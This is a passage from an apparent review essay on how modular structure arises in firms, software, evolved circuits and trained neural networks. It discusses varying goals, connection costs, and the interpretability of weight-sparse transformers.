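The loose group's program had the lower propagation cost for all five types of program. Chance alone would produce this result about 3% of the time. The abstract mentions differences of up to a factor of eight, but the largest in these figures is about six. Even the smaller ratios have practical consequences. In Solaris, which has 12,081 source files, a change to one file could affect about 2,700 on average. The density of direct calls does not explain the pattern, because Gnumeric has a higher density than StarCalc but less than half its propagation cost.

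The sample is small, with only five types of program, and StarWriter and StarCalc came from the same company. MacCormack and colleagues matched the programs by purpose and approximate size, but did not check that they had the same features. (Solaris was too big to match any version of Linux, which is why there is a second pair.) Open-source projects also often start after a type of product has matured, so their programmers may have learned from earlier designs.

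Gnumeric had by far the highest propagation cost of the open-source programs, so MacCormack and colleagues looked at who had written it. One person had made almost 40% of the changes, and the top four contributors about 70%. In the Apache web server, whose propagation cost is below 1%, the top four had made less than 25%. MacCormack and colleagues concluded that Gnumeric's developers were not really a loose group, which would make its high propagation cost consistent with mirroring. This is plausible, but they reclassified the group after seeing the result. They also acknowledge that causation may run the other way. The number of people contributing each year fell from over 50 to between 10 and 15, and a tangled design may have discouraged newcomers.

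Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies of mirroring. Of the studies that described industries and firms, 70% strongly supported the hypothesis, 22% partly supported it and 8% did not. Of the descriptive studies of open collaborative projects, most of them about software, 56% did not support it. That seems to contradict the 2012 test, but that test compared how loosely coupled whole groups and whole programs were, while the stricter hypothesis predicts which people will have ties. Volunteers who have never met can still work on files that depend heavily on each other. Colfer and Baldwin think digital tools let these volunteers coordinate in other ways. In an earlier version of the review (Colfer and Baldwin, 2010), they called one of these ways "actionable transparency", meaning roughly that contributors can see the current design and act on what they see.

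Firms have exceptions too, and some are deliberate. A company can divide its product into modules even though its employees could easily coordinate work on a non-modular one. It can also build a close long-term relationship with another company and share work on parts that depend heavily on each other. Colfer and Baldwin warn that close mirroring can be a trap. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark found that market leadership in photolithography equipment changed hands with each new generation. The leaders had organised themselves around the existing design and responded badly when innovations changed how the parts fitted together. Colfer and Baldwin therefore recommend that firms in fast-changing industries know about more of the technology than they make themselves.

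### Too many modules

Dividing a product too finely can also cause problems. When Intel developed its Itanium processor, as many as 500 engineers and programmers worked in separate groups, each on one piece of the chip. In mid-1996 they put the pieces together on a plan for the first time and found that the chip was too large to manufacture economically. A new manufacturing process solved that problem. But when engineers sped up slow signals in one module, they disrupted the timing in others, and a single change could force several hundred people to redo their work.

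Ethiraj and Levinthal, who use Itanium as their example, built a simulation to study this problem. Each simulated firm makes 30 yes-or-no decisions, which fall into five true modules of six, with many dependencies inside each module and a few between them. Every decision contributes a random amount between 0 and 1 to performance, and the amount changes whenever that decision, or one it depends on, changes. The firm doesn't know the true modules. It divides the decisions equally among some number of teams, and in each round every team considers reversing one of its decisions. The team goes ahead if its own score would improve, whatever happens to the other teams' scores.

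After 100 rounds, firms with five teams had an average performance of 0.680. Firms with one team reached 0.663, while those with 30 teams fluctuated between 0.565 and 0.575. Three or six teams did about as well as five, but ten or more did significantly worse. Firms with one team improved slowly because they tried only one change per round, but they had reached 0.685 by round 1,000. Firms with 30 teams never settled, because each team's improvements kept disrupting the others' work.

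Ethiraj and Levinthal conclude that a firm unsure of the right number of modules should err on the side of too few. When they also let firms copy modules from one another, each missing module lowered performance by 0.0059 on average, and each extra one by 0.0075. The difference per module is small, but a firm with five true modules can have at most four too few and as many as 25 too many, so much of the danger of extra modules comes from how many there can be. The advice reversed for firms that only copied modules and never improved their own, but Ethiraj and Levinthal admit that such firms are hard to find.

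### Selected or designed

Competition can explain the modules in firms only if there are enough different designs to choose from. In Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulations, firms that only copied modules from more successful firms, and made no improvements of their own, gained very little when there were ten firms, because they soon became alike. They gained more when there were 100. A real company usually has far fewer alternatives to choose from internally. Intel and its partner Hewlett-Packard, for example, backed a single design for Itanium, at an estimated cost of $5 billion.

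Open-source software is closer to a system shaped by selection. MacCormack and colleagues suggest that contributors choose among many young projects and join the modular ones, where they can help without learning the whole program. The large projects that survive would then be modular even if their initial designs were no more modular than those of companies. The 2012 study included only successful projects with at least about 300 source files, so this selection could have produced its results even if programs don't tend to mirror the structure of the organisations that write them. Companies apply different criteria, such as speed and memory use, which MacCormack and colleagues think might even favour less modular designs.

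Deliberate design also matters, as Mozilla's redesign shows. Chen and Crilly explain in *From modularity to emergence* (2016) that designers use modules to divide a system into manageable parts that they can develop and modify fairly independently. But designers have limited control over the result. Finding the best way to divide a large system is computationally intractable, according to work that Ethiraj and Levinthal cite. The managers who worked with MacCormack and colleagues almost always believed their designs were highly modular, but the boxes they drew on whiteboards rarely matched the calls between files.

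Some of the structure may arise without competition or planning. Colfer and Baldwin argue that mirroring saves scarce mental effort and can develop unintentionally, as people form ties where problems keep occurring and drop them elsewhere.

Nobody can keep the whole system in mind, whether they are volunteers joining a readable project, engineers dividing up a chip or colleagues who talk only when they need to. Gradient descent doesn't have this limitation, because training can improve part of a network without anyone understanding that part. Firms are therefore weaker evidence than organisms that selection alone produces modules.

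## Circuits evolved under changing goals

In 2005 the systems biologists Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon produced modules through selection without rewarding modularity. They evolved small networks on a computer, first with a fixed task and then with modularly varying goals, which repeatedly recombined the same subtasks. The fixed task produced the usual tangled networks, while the varying goals produced networks with a module for each subtask. Wentworth bases his answer to his puzzle on this experiment, so the answer depends on how reliable and general the result is.

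### Two goals with the same parts

One set of experiments used logic circuits made of NAND gates. A NAND gate has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 only when both are 1. With enough of these gates, one can build any logical operation. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, give this pair of goals for a circuit with four inputs:

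$$G_1 = (x \text{ XOR } y) \text{ AND } (w \text{ XOR } z)$$

$$G_2 = (x \text{ XOR } y) \text{ OR } (w \text{ XOR } z)$$

XOR outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. Both goals therefore need the same two subcircuits, one that compares $x$ with $y$ and one that compares $w$ with $z$. The goals differ only in how they combine the two outputs.

| Do $x$ and $y$ differ? | Do $w$ and $z$ differ? | Correct output for $G_1$ | Correct output for $G_2$ |
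|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 1 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |

The genetic algorithm started from random circuits, scored each one by how often its output was correct, and mutated circuits by rewiring their gates. When the goal was always $G_1$, the algorithm typically produced a tangled circuit of ten gates. When the goal switched between $G_1$ and $G_2$ every 20 generations, it typically produced a circuit of eleven gates in three modules. Two modules computed XOR, and the third computed AND or OR, depending on the current goal.

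A modular circuit for $G_1$ needs ten NAND gates, four for each XOR and two for the AND. The tangled circuit also has ten, so size does not explain why it evolved instead. Kashtan and colleagues point out that tangled solutions far outnumber modular ones, so a blind search is more likely to find a tangled one.

A modular circuit can adapt more easily than a tangled one when the goal switches. If the two XOR modules output $a$ and $b$, three more gates can compute OR as NAND(NAND($a$,$a$), NAND($b$,$b$)). Moving one input of the first gate from $a$ to $b$, and one input of the second from $b$ to $a$, makes the same three gates compute AND. Just after a switch from $G_2$ to $G_1$, the old circuit is right for 8 of the 16 possible inputs. Moving one wire makes it right for 12, and moving the other makes it right for all 16. Selection can favor each step, and neither step disturbs the XOR modules.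 In a tangled circuit, moving a wire for one purpose may disrupt another function that uses the same wire.

Kashtan and Alon ran a similar experiment with small neural networks, which had to recognise patterns in the left and right halves of an eight-pixel image. The goal again alternated between AND and OR.

### Scores and speed

Kashtan and Alon measured modularity with $Q_m$, the normalised score that Parter and colleagues later applied to bacteria. In the simplified networks of the 2009 paper, non-modular designs score around 0 and modular ones typically score above 0.2, out of a maximum of 1.

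Clune, Mouret and Lipson, from another laboratory, used the image task in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), a study of connection costs. They reported the ordinary $Q$, which isn't directly comparable with $Q_m$. With a constant goal and no connection cost, the median network scored 0.18. Switching goals raised modularity to roughly 0.4 at the most favourable switching rates, and the effect was weaker when the goal changed too slowly.

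Switching also made evolution faster. In simulations published in 2007 by Kashtan, Alon and a colleague, populations that started out random reached a perfect solution in fewer generations under modularly varying goals than under a constant goal. The speed-up grew roughly as the 0.7th power of the time needed under a constant goal. So if one goal takes ten times as long as another when held constant, its speed-up is about five times larger, and it takes only about twice as long under switching.

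In the control, the goals changed but shared no subgoals. The population usually evolved neither modules nor a good solution to any of the goals, and the changes rarely sped up evolution.

### A model that algebra can solve

The proposed explanation is that, over many switches, the population settles on circuits that solve the current goal and are only a few mutations away from solving the others. Many circuits solve $G_1$, but the populations that recover fastest after a switch to $G_2$ are those with a solution to $G_2$ close by. The two movable wires suggest that modular circuits have this property.

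Kashtan and colleagues built their 2009 model to make this precise. They replaced the circuit with a matrix $A$, which turns a list of input numbers $v$ into a list of outputs $Av$. Fitness falls with the distance between the actual and desired outputs, $u$, and also with the size of the matrix entries:

$$F(A) = F_0 - \varepsilon \sum_{i,j} a_{ij}^2 - \lVert Av - u \rVert^2$$

Here $F_0$ is the maximum benefit and $\varepsilon$ is a small number, because getting the output right matters much more than keeping the entries small.

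Suppose a matrix with entries $a_{ij}$ maps two inputs, $v_1$ and $v_2$, to two outputs. Goal 1 is to turn (1, 1) into (1, 1), and goal 2 is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1). The first output is $a_{11}v_1 + a_{12}v_2$, so goal 1 requires $a_{11} + a_{12} = 1$ and goal 2 requires $a_{11} - a_{12} = 1$. Each equation describes a line of equally correct solutions. The lines cross at $a_{11} = 1$, $a_{12} = 0$, where the first output does not depend on the second input. By the same reasoning, the second output does not depend on the first input, so the only matrix that satisfies both goals is modular.

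If goal 1 never changes, the point on its line with the lowest penalty is $a_{11} = a_{12} = \tfrac{1}{2}$, which mixes the two inputs. The best matrix for goal 1 has ½ in every position and a penalty of $\varepsilon$, while the modular matrix has a penalty of $2\varepsilon$. A constant goal therefore favours the non-modular matrix.

The model also explains the speed-up. Kashtan and colleagues assumed that the matrix changes in proportion to the slope of the fitness function, which is what gradient descent does with a loss. When $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the matrix under goal 1 approaches the line of solutions at a rate of 4.02, but then moves along it towards the best point at a rate of only 0.02, because only the tiny cost term distinguishes one point on the line from another. If the goals alternate very quickly, their effects average out, and the matrix approaches the crossing point from every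 direction at a rate of 2.02, about a hundred times faster than it moves along the line under goal 1.

When the goals stop varying, the matrix drifts back along the line to the tangled optimum, so the modules last only as long as the variation does. In three or more dimensions, the solutions to two random goals almost never meet, which explains the confusion in the control. However, some pairs of non-modular goals share a solution, and switching between them speeds up evolution but produces a tangled matrix. The speed-up therefore comes from the shared solution, and modules appear only if that solution is itself modular.

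The logic circuits differ from this model because no single circuit can satisfy both $G_1$ and $G_2$, which require different outputs for the same inputs. In the model, a single matrix can satisfy both goals, so once evolution finds it, nothing has to change when the goal switches. Kashtan and colleagues brought the model closer to the circuits by giving the two goals slightly different modular solutions. The matrix still became modular, and then moved back and forth between the two solutions. But these solutions were close together by design, whereas evolution had to find neighbouring solutions for the circuits among a huge number of others.

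### An attempt to repeat the result

A team mentored by Wentworth at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a programme for people new to the field, tried to repeat the neural-network experiment. Their networks did not become modular under either constant or switching goals, and varying the mutation rate, population size and selection method made no difference. *Selection Theorems* (CallumMcDougall, 2022) collects the team's posts.

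The team tentatively concluded that the replication had mostly failed. They had not tried the logic circuits, and their rule for choosing parents was simpler than the original. But they argued that an effect as general as the one Kashtan and Alon proposed shouldn't depend on such details.

They suggested two explanations. Repeated switching between the same two goals might select networks that handle that particular switch well, and a finely tuned non-modular network might do this better than a modular one. Alternatively, their algorithm might have been unable to find modular solutions. To distinguish between these explanations, they proposed drawing goals at random from a large set with the same subtasks, so that the same goal would rarely or never recur.

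Clune and colleagues' results count against the first explanation, at least as a general rule, because their networks also switched repeatedly between the same two goals and did become more modular. The two findings suggest that the effect is real in some set-ups but fragile. In a later post, the team reported that the neural-network result still had not replicated. They asked others to test the logic circuits and said Kashtan was willing to share the original code.

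One reader tried the random-goal proposal with gradient descent. The network saw two handwritten digits, $x$ and $y$, side by side. It had to predict $x + y$ when the goal was constant and $ax + by$ when the goal varied, with new whole numbers for $a$ and $b$ after every ten passes through the data. The reader then replaced one digit and measured how much the network's activations changed relative to their size. In a modular network, the part that handles the other digit should stay the same. The average change was 0.68 with the constant goal and 0.55 with varying goals, over about four runs of each.

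This is weak support, because the varying version sometimes failed to learn anything and the reader was dissatisfied with the measure. A network would also score lower on that measure if more of its activity were common to all images, whether or not it had separate parts for the two digits.

### What makes a goal modular

The Safety Camp team noticed that the original account never defined a modular goal. They proposed calling a change of goal modular if some network good at the first goal differs from some network good at the second only inside a single module. The change between $G_1$ and $G_2$ is modular by this definition, since the two circuits described above differ only in their last three gates.

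The definition turned out to be too loose. As a commenter pointed out, large networks often need only a fraction of their parameters for a given task. If a tenth of the parameters is enough, two unrelated tasks could pass the test because one could change only that tenth. The commenter suggested first discarding the parameters that do nothing. The team thought this was promising but did not develop it.

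Even a repaired definition would guarantee only that a suitable pair of modular networks exists, not that selection would find it. The team expected selection to find such a pair because a network whose changes are confined to a tenth of its parameters has far fewer directions to search after a switch. But a tangled pair could need even fewer changes. The argument therefore also has to show that such tangled pairs are rare or hard to reach, which neither the original account nor the team's definition does.

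The 2009 model defines a goal as modular if its inputs and outputs can be sorted into groups so that the outputs in each group depend only on the inputs in that group. $G_1$ does not meet this definition, because its single output depends on all four inputs. The exact results and the circuit simulations therefore concern different kinds of goal, so the proofs do not automatically apply to the circuits.

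Varying goals may also be unnecessary. In *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (2013), Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues evolved two matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product had to equal a fixed target. One target was the identity matrix, which is as modular as a goal can be because it passes each input straight to its own output. Almost all solutions for this target are still non-modular, since any invertible $A$ works if $B$ is its inverse. Mutations that added a random number to an entry led to these non-modular solutions, but mutations that multiplied an entry by a random number led to modular ones, even though the goal never changed and connections were not penalized.

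Multiplication has this effect because small entries stay small. If an entry is 0.001, multiplying it by 1.5 barely changes it, whereas adding 0.5 creates a strong new connection. Friedlander, Alon and colleagues argue that multiplication also describes real mutations better, because their effects on how strongly molecules bind tend to multiply. The modules did not appear when selection was too strict, because the population could not search widely enough. Gradient descent may not benefit from the effect of multiplication, since the equivalence that Whitelam and colleagues found applies to mutations that add random numbers.

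### Goals that vary in nature

In a doctoral thesis, Kashtan compared the subgoals to basic functions such as eating, moving and mating, which organisms need in different combinations at different times. The comparison is plausible, but it is hard to tell how often real environments vary in this way. *How Evolution Learns to Generalise* (2015) describes systematic variation as "ubiquitous in natural environments", but this is a premise for its simulations. Clune and colleagues, more cautiously, write that it is unclear how many environments change modularly and whether they change often enough.

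The timing matters because populations in these simulations adapt to each new goal by mutation. Twenty generations take about ten hours for bacteria that divide every half hour, and about five centuries for humans. Organisms can respond to many environmental changes, such as the arrival of winter or the loss of a nutrient, by switching genes on or off, without new mutations. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner draw this distinction between the varying-goals account and their own, in which a single set of genes must produce several patterns of activity. A bacterium that makes histidine only when it needs to seems closer to their account, so we could not tell from even a firm link between habitat and modularity which account was right. That link largely disappeared when Takemoto used newer data.

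Kashtan and colleagues also cite a study which found that proteins whose function has stayed nearly constant, such as those in the ribosome, tend to be less modular in structure than proteins found in only a few types of cell. This fits their prediction, but the more modular proteins have also repeatedly duplicated and specialised during evolution, and duplication can produce modules by itself.

These examples reflect a broader claim that the structure of a selected system mirrors the structure of its environment. Kashtan and colleagues call evolved modularity "an internal representation of the modularity found in the world", and Wentworth took a similar view of both organisms and trained networks. The 2009 model supports the claim in a strict sense, because the blocks of the evolved matrix match the blocks of correlated inputs and outputs in the goals. *Facilitated Variation* adds evidence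 from simulations. Populations that evolved under modular variation had genomes in which a small mutation could greatly change one module while barely affecting the others. This prepared them for new goals, provided those goals resembled the old ones.

The constant-goal experiments limit the claim, however. $G_1$ contains two separate XOR problems whether or not the goal changes, but the circuits that evolved for $G_1$ alone did not reflect this separation. The structure of the evolved circuits reflected how their goals varied. A person may therefore see separate parts in a task even when selection does not favor keeping them separate in the circuit.

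### Mixed data and switching goals

Most neural networks train on shuffled data, with many kinds of example in each batch. In the 2009 model, this should work as well as switching between goals, because very rapid switching is equivalent to averaging them. A linear network trained by gradient descent on examples of both goals at once would reach the same modular solution. The examples must be sufficiently varied, but the goals do not have to alternate.

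This works only because the two goals never contradict each other. Kashtan and Alon's $G_1$ and $G_2$, by contrast, disagree on 8 of the 16 inputs, so a network trained on a mixture of the two could not satisfy both on those eight without an extra input identifying the current goal. With that input, the network could handle both goals using the same weights, much as a language model follows different instructions without retraining. This would be closer to Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's gene networks than to Kashtan and Alon's experiment, where the circuit itself had to change at every switch.

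Some researchers have therefore changed the training schedule. Sandbrink (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, trained linear networks on one task after another in blocks. Each network's design included a layer of gates that could turn groups of ordinary weights up or down, and gradient descent adjusted both the gates and the weights. During training, the weights formed modules for the different tasks, and the gates learned to select the right ones. The gates had to learn faster than the weights, stay non-negative and have a limited range.

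Ratier-Werbin, Lozano and Ruiz-García (2026), in *Dynamical Batching*, tested ordinary networks without gates. A network with 50 hidden neurons had to sort points into three intertwined spiral arms. Under a uniform schedule, every batch contained equal numbers of points from each arm. Under a cycling schedule, each arm in turn was overrepresented for 320 training steps, peaking at about 90% of the batch. The network classified 95% of new points correctly after the cycling schedule, compared with 59% after the uniform one.

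Ratier-Werbin and colleagues then found the smallest set of weights that accounted for 80% of the weights' movement as the emphasis passed from arm to arm. The set contained 19% of the weights with cycling and 32% with uniform batches, where the movement was mostly random drift from training. It was also more stable with cycling. Of the weights that belonged to the set in either of two successive cycles, 59% belonged in both, compared with 33% for uniform batches. A larger network that learned the task under both schedules showed the same pattern, so better accuracy alone did not explain the difference.

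But these weights were a shared set that changed whenever the emphasis changed, rather than a separate module for each arm. Any regular cycle might also have this effect, even one that emphasised arbitrary groups of points, and Ratier-Werbin and colleagues did not include such a control. Nor have they tested whether the network needs these particular weights to switch. They suggest freezing them late in training and comparing the damage with that from freezing the same number of randomly chosen weights.

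## Networks evolved or trained at a cost per connection

Modules can also evolve when the goal never changes, if each connection carries a cost. Longer nerve fibres take up more space, use more energy and delay signals more. Santiago Ramón y Cajal, a founder of neuroscience, suggested in 1899 that pressure to keep these costs low might make the brain modular as a side effect. Clune and colleagues' 2013 experiments tested this idea in evolving networks.

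### The eight-pixel retina

The main task used an artificial retina of eight pixels, four on each side. Certain four-pixel patterns counted as objects, and these patterns differed slightly between the two sides. The network had to detect whether there was an object on both sides. A modular network could check each side separately and combine the results. A network's performance was the share of all 256 possible images it classified correctly.

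Each run started with a population of 1,000 random networks and lasted 25,000 generations. Mutations could add a connection, remove one or change its strength. In 50 runs, selection was based on performance alone. In another 50, it also favoured networks with a low connection cost, defined as the sum of the squared lengths of a network's connections. Performance still mattered more, because the algorithm used connection cost in selection only 25% of the time.

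| Result | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median $Q$ | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median share of images correct | 98% | 100% |
| Runs that put left and right inputs in different groups | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with one node that solved the left half and another that solved the right | 0% | 39% |

The increase in $Q$ is the weakest evidence among these results, because sparse networks tend to have higher $Q$ anyway. Clune and colleagues also tried a task that could not be divided into halves, detecting whether any four of the eight pixels were on. The connection cost raised $Q$ there too, but by less. The separated inputs and the nodes that each solved half the problem are better evidence, because they match the structure of the task.

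A search for good networks of every kind helped to explain the result by finding perfect networks at many levels of connection cost and modularity. Selection on performance alone therefore did not favour modular networks, but the perfect networks with the lowest connection cost were all highly modular. When mutations removed connections ten times as often as they added them, no modules evolved and the number of connections did not fall, so selection had to favour low connection cost directly.

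Modularity and performance rose in much the same way when the cost depended only on the number of connections and not on their length. The effect also appeared in logic tasks made of several XOR problems, where nearly every run with a connection cost produced a separate module for each problem.

Clune and colleagues then took networks that had solved the task perfectly and changed the goal from detecting an object on both sides to detecting one on either side. Networks evolved with a connection cost adapted in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for networks evolved without one. For the opposite change, the medians were 12 and 222.5 generations. The modules appeared because selection favored networks with lower connection costs, so their origin doesn't depend on the later benefit of adaptability. Selection for adaptability could have added to them afterwards.

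With a constant goal, a connection cost produced about as much modularity as switching goals did at the most effective rate. Combining the two produced the highest modularity scores.

### Brains and bacteria

Wentworth doubts that connection costs are the main cause of modularity in biology. If they were a tight constraint, he argues, organisms would spend a large share of their resources on connections, and most don't seem to. A bacterium, for example, needs few copies of each signalling molecule, so making them takes few resources. He also thinks the explanation requires a delicate balance between the cost of connections and their benefit. Modularity is so common, across so many scales and organisms, that he expects a more robust cause.

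He makes an exception for the human brain, and the evidence supports him. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and several studies that Clune and colleagues cite suggest that nervous systems have nearly the shortest wiring they could have. This shows that the proposed selection pressure on wiring length exists, though it doesn't prove that the brain's modules arose because of it.

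The case for bacteria is much weaker. Clune and colleagues suggest some connection costs other than energy use. An extra step in a signalling pathway can delay an urgent response. Only a limited number of regulatory proteins can fit near a gene, and a protein's surface can bind only so many partners. Wentworth's argument about resources does not rule these costs out, but they still need testing. Saving resources can also have the opposite effect, because a cell that keeps fewer parts may end up with more connections between them, as in the partly merged pathways of *Buchnera*.

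The results of the retina experiments held even when selection took the cost into account every time, which seems to answer the worry about a delicate balance. But the algorithm treated performance and cost as separate objectives and kept networks that represented many different trade-offs between them, an advantage that organisms lack. In nature, both affect a single quantity, the number of surviving offspring, so the size of the cost relative to the benefit matters more, and Wentworth's objection is still open on this point.

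### Near neighbours

Distance may limit connections even where they use little energy. Most cells act on their neighbours, through direct contact or through chemicals that spread a short way. Muscle cells have to lie side by side for their forces to add up, and the cells that digest food have to be where the food is. Cells that must interact a lot therefore have to stay in small, compact groups.

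In an artificial neural network, a neuron can take input from any neuron in the previous layer, and no connection is longer than another. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) note in *Seeing is Believing* that shuffling the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, changes neither the loss nor the most common penalties on weights. In a brain, the cost of connecting two neurons depends on where they are. Liu and colleagues conjecture that this difference explains why brains are remarkably modular and artificial networks are not.

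Locality is a plausible explanation for modularity in bodies and brains, but modularity doesn't require it. The modularity score $Q$ depends on which neurons connect and not on where they sit, so a network could be perfectly modular with each module's neurons scattered at random. Distance matters only because it penalizes most possible connections, and the retina networks became modular when every connection carried the same penalty. In ordinary training, the lack of a penalty on connections may therefore matter more than the lack of distance between neurons. Locality also explains little inside a bacterium, because proteins can drift across it in a fraction of a second.

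### Charging for length during training

Liu and colleagues added the missing cost to gradient descent, in a method they called brain-inspired modular training. They placed each neuron at a point in space, with each layer forming a row, and trained the network on this loss:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \sum d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|$$

$\ell_{\text{pred}}$ is the usual loss for wrong predictions, $w_{ij}$ is the weight between neurons $i$ and $j$, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them, and $\lambda$ sets how much the connection cost matters. The full version also includes a small penalty on each neuron's bias, a constant added to its input. If all the distances are equal, the connection cost becomes a standard penalty on the absolute size of the weights.

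The two-input matrix from Kashtan and colleagues' 2009 model can illustrate why the type of penalty matters. Under the model's constant goal, the first output can either mix both inputs, with weights of ½ and ½, or use only the input directly opposite, with weights of 1 and 0. Suppose the straight connection has length 1 and the diagonal one has length 2.

| Penalty | Cost of mixing (½, ½) | Cost of separating (1, 0) |
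|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sum of absolute values | 1 | 1 |
| Number of connections | 2 | 1 |
| Absolute value times length | 1.5 | 1 |

Penalising the squares of the weights favours mixing inputs, while penalising their absolute values favours neither mixing inputs nor using one input per output. Penalising the number of connections favours one input per output, but both outputs could then use the same input, which would not be modular. Only penalising the length of connections makes each output use the input opposite it, and in this example that depends on someone having placed the right input there.

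Neurons may well start in the wrong places, and gradient descent cannot move them. It can only weaken a long connection, and it may get stuck if the network needs that connection. Liu and colleagues therefore added a swapping step. Every 200 training steps, the algorithm picks the neurons in each layer with the largest total weights. It tries swapping the position of each with that of every other neuron in the layer and makes the swap that shortens the wiring most, if any does. Both neurons keep their connections, so the network's output stays the same.

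In one test, a network had to compute two formulas, one using only inputs 2 and 4 and the other only inputs 1 and 3. It split into two parallel parts, visible in a drawing of its weights. Penalizing connections raised the test loss from 0.0058 to 0.0074. For a formula that required an intermediate result, the loss rose about elevenfold but remained small. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98.0%.

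Structural modules did not always have separate functions. A network trained to add numbers modulo 59 (keeping only the remainder after division by 59) developed three parallel modules that shared one function. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compared the modules to voters in a majority vote, although a vote among three should usually give the same result after losing one voter.

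Liu and colleagues also had to adjust the cost by hand. For the formulas, they made $\lambda$ ten times larger for the middle half of training and then lowered it, which gives some support to Wentworth's point about balance. All the networks were small enough to train on an ordinary laptop processor within two hours, and they left open whether the method would work on large language models.

### Transformers with most weights at zero

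Two years later, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) applied a related constraint to language models. They limited the number of connections instead of penalizing each one. After every training step, their algorithm kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The limit started loose and tightened, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end. The algorithm also set a milder limit on activations, leaving about one in four nonzero.

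Gao and colleagues trained the models to predict Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. In one, the model had to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for a *circuit*, the smallest part of the network that could still do the task well. They gave every node, such as a neuron or a channel between layers, a switch. They then trained the switches, with the weights fixed, to keep both the task errors and the number of active nodes low. Switched-off nodes stayed at their average activation rather than zero.

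Compared with dense models, which have no limit on nonzero weights, sparse models that predicted code about equally well had circuits with about one-sixteenth as many connections. Removing only a circuit's few nodes badly damaged the network's performance on the circuit's task.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in an early layer responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an *attention head*, a component that copies information from earlier in the text, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. That value determines which closing mark the model predicts. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the whole network, few enough for a person to inspect them all.

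Another circuit determined whether a list needed one closing bracket or two. It detected opening brackets and averaged this signal over all the text so far, so the average was higher inside a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence for an explanation than the small size of a circuit.

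Some concepts remained spread over several nodes that also had other functions, especially in harder tasks. A small circuit is not necessarily a functional module, because other tasks may depend on the same nodes.

At a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the models' predictions less accurate. Making a model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gave both smaller circuits and better predictions. However, Leo Gao wrote in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that clean interactions come "at a terrible cost". Gao and colleagues estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of similar ability, and they did not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

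The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) reports that it is still hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Researchers have trained larger models by accepting less sparsity. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses models with about 416 million weights, trained to choose steps in computer-checked proofs. Even the sparsest keeps a tenth of its weights, or about 42 million.

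### Whether the small circuits are real

In February 2026 Jacob Drori repeated the work on short stories and reported the results in a post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Drori confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but showed that pruning could also find circuits for behaviour the model did not have. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the model should continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

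Another test gave the circuits new sentences that each mentioned two people, where the right pronoun, "him" or "her", matched the first. During pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second. When both people had the same gender, the original model was still right 81% of the time, so it could not have been relying on that shortcut. Many of the pruned circuits were wrong almost every time on these sentences.

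Drori blames the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training is promising. Switching off thousands of nodes changes the input to the remaining ones, so the search for a small circuit can find nodes that produce the right answer through a different computation from the full network's. Drori also set the removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao's team had set them to their average values. Using zero usually gave smaller circuits but may have made the circuits less faithful. With averages, even the simple pronoun task needed about 100 nodes.

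In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one nonzero weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, such as words near verbs of speaking. A weight counted as interpretable if its rule reliably accounted for at least three quarters of the weight's effect on new text and covered no more than half of all positions. About 15% of the weights passed in Gao's sparse model and 10% in Drori's, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training therefore increased the share of interpretable weights, although most nonzero weights in the sparse models still failed the test. Because the test involves no search for circuits, this result does not depend on the disputed pruning.

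The timing of the constraint seems to matter as well. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed weights from an image-recognition transformer after ordinary training, then trained it further to recover its accuracy. This made the wiring more modular without dividing the work more cleanly among circuits. Zhang measured how much more cleanly the weights divided into groups than shuffled copies did, and this measure doubled with 70% of the weights removed and nearly quadrupled with 90% removed. But the circuits for recognising particular classes of object, such as alligators, contained about 15% of all nodes in the dense model and slightly more in the pruned ones, and they overlapped at least as much after pruning.

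The sixteenfold difference in circuit size that Gao's team reported may be partly due to measuring circuits in connections, since any set of nodes has fewer connections in a sparse network. Zhang's pruned circuits had three to nine times fewer weights than the dense ones but no fewer nodes. Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits in the sparse models on two of three tasks, so the choice of unit probably doesn't account for the whole difference. But Drori's counts came from the same pruning method that produced the unfaithful circuits.

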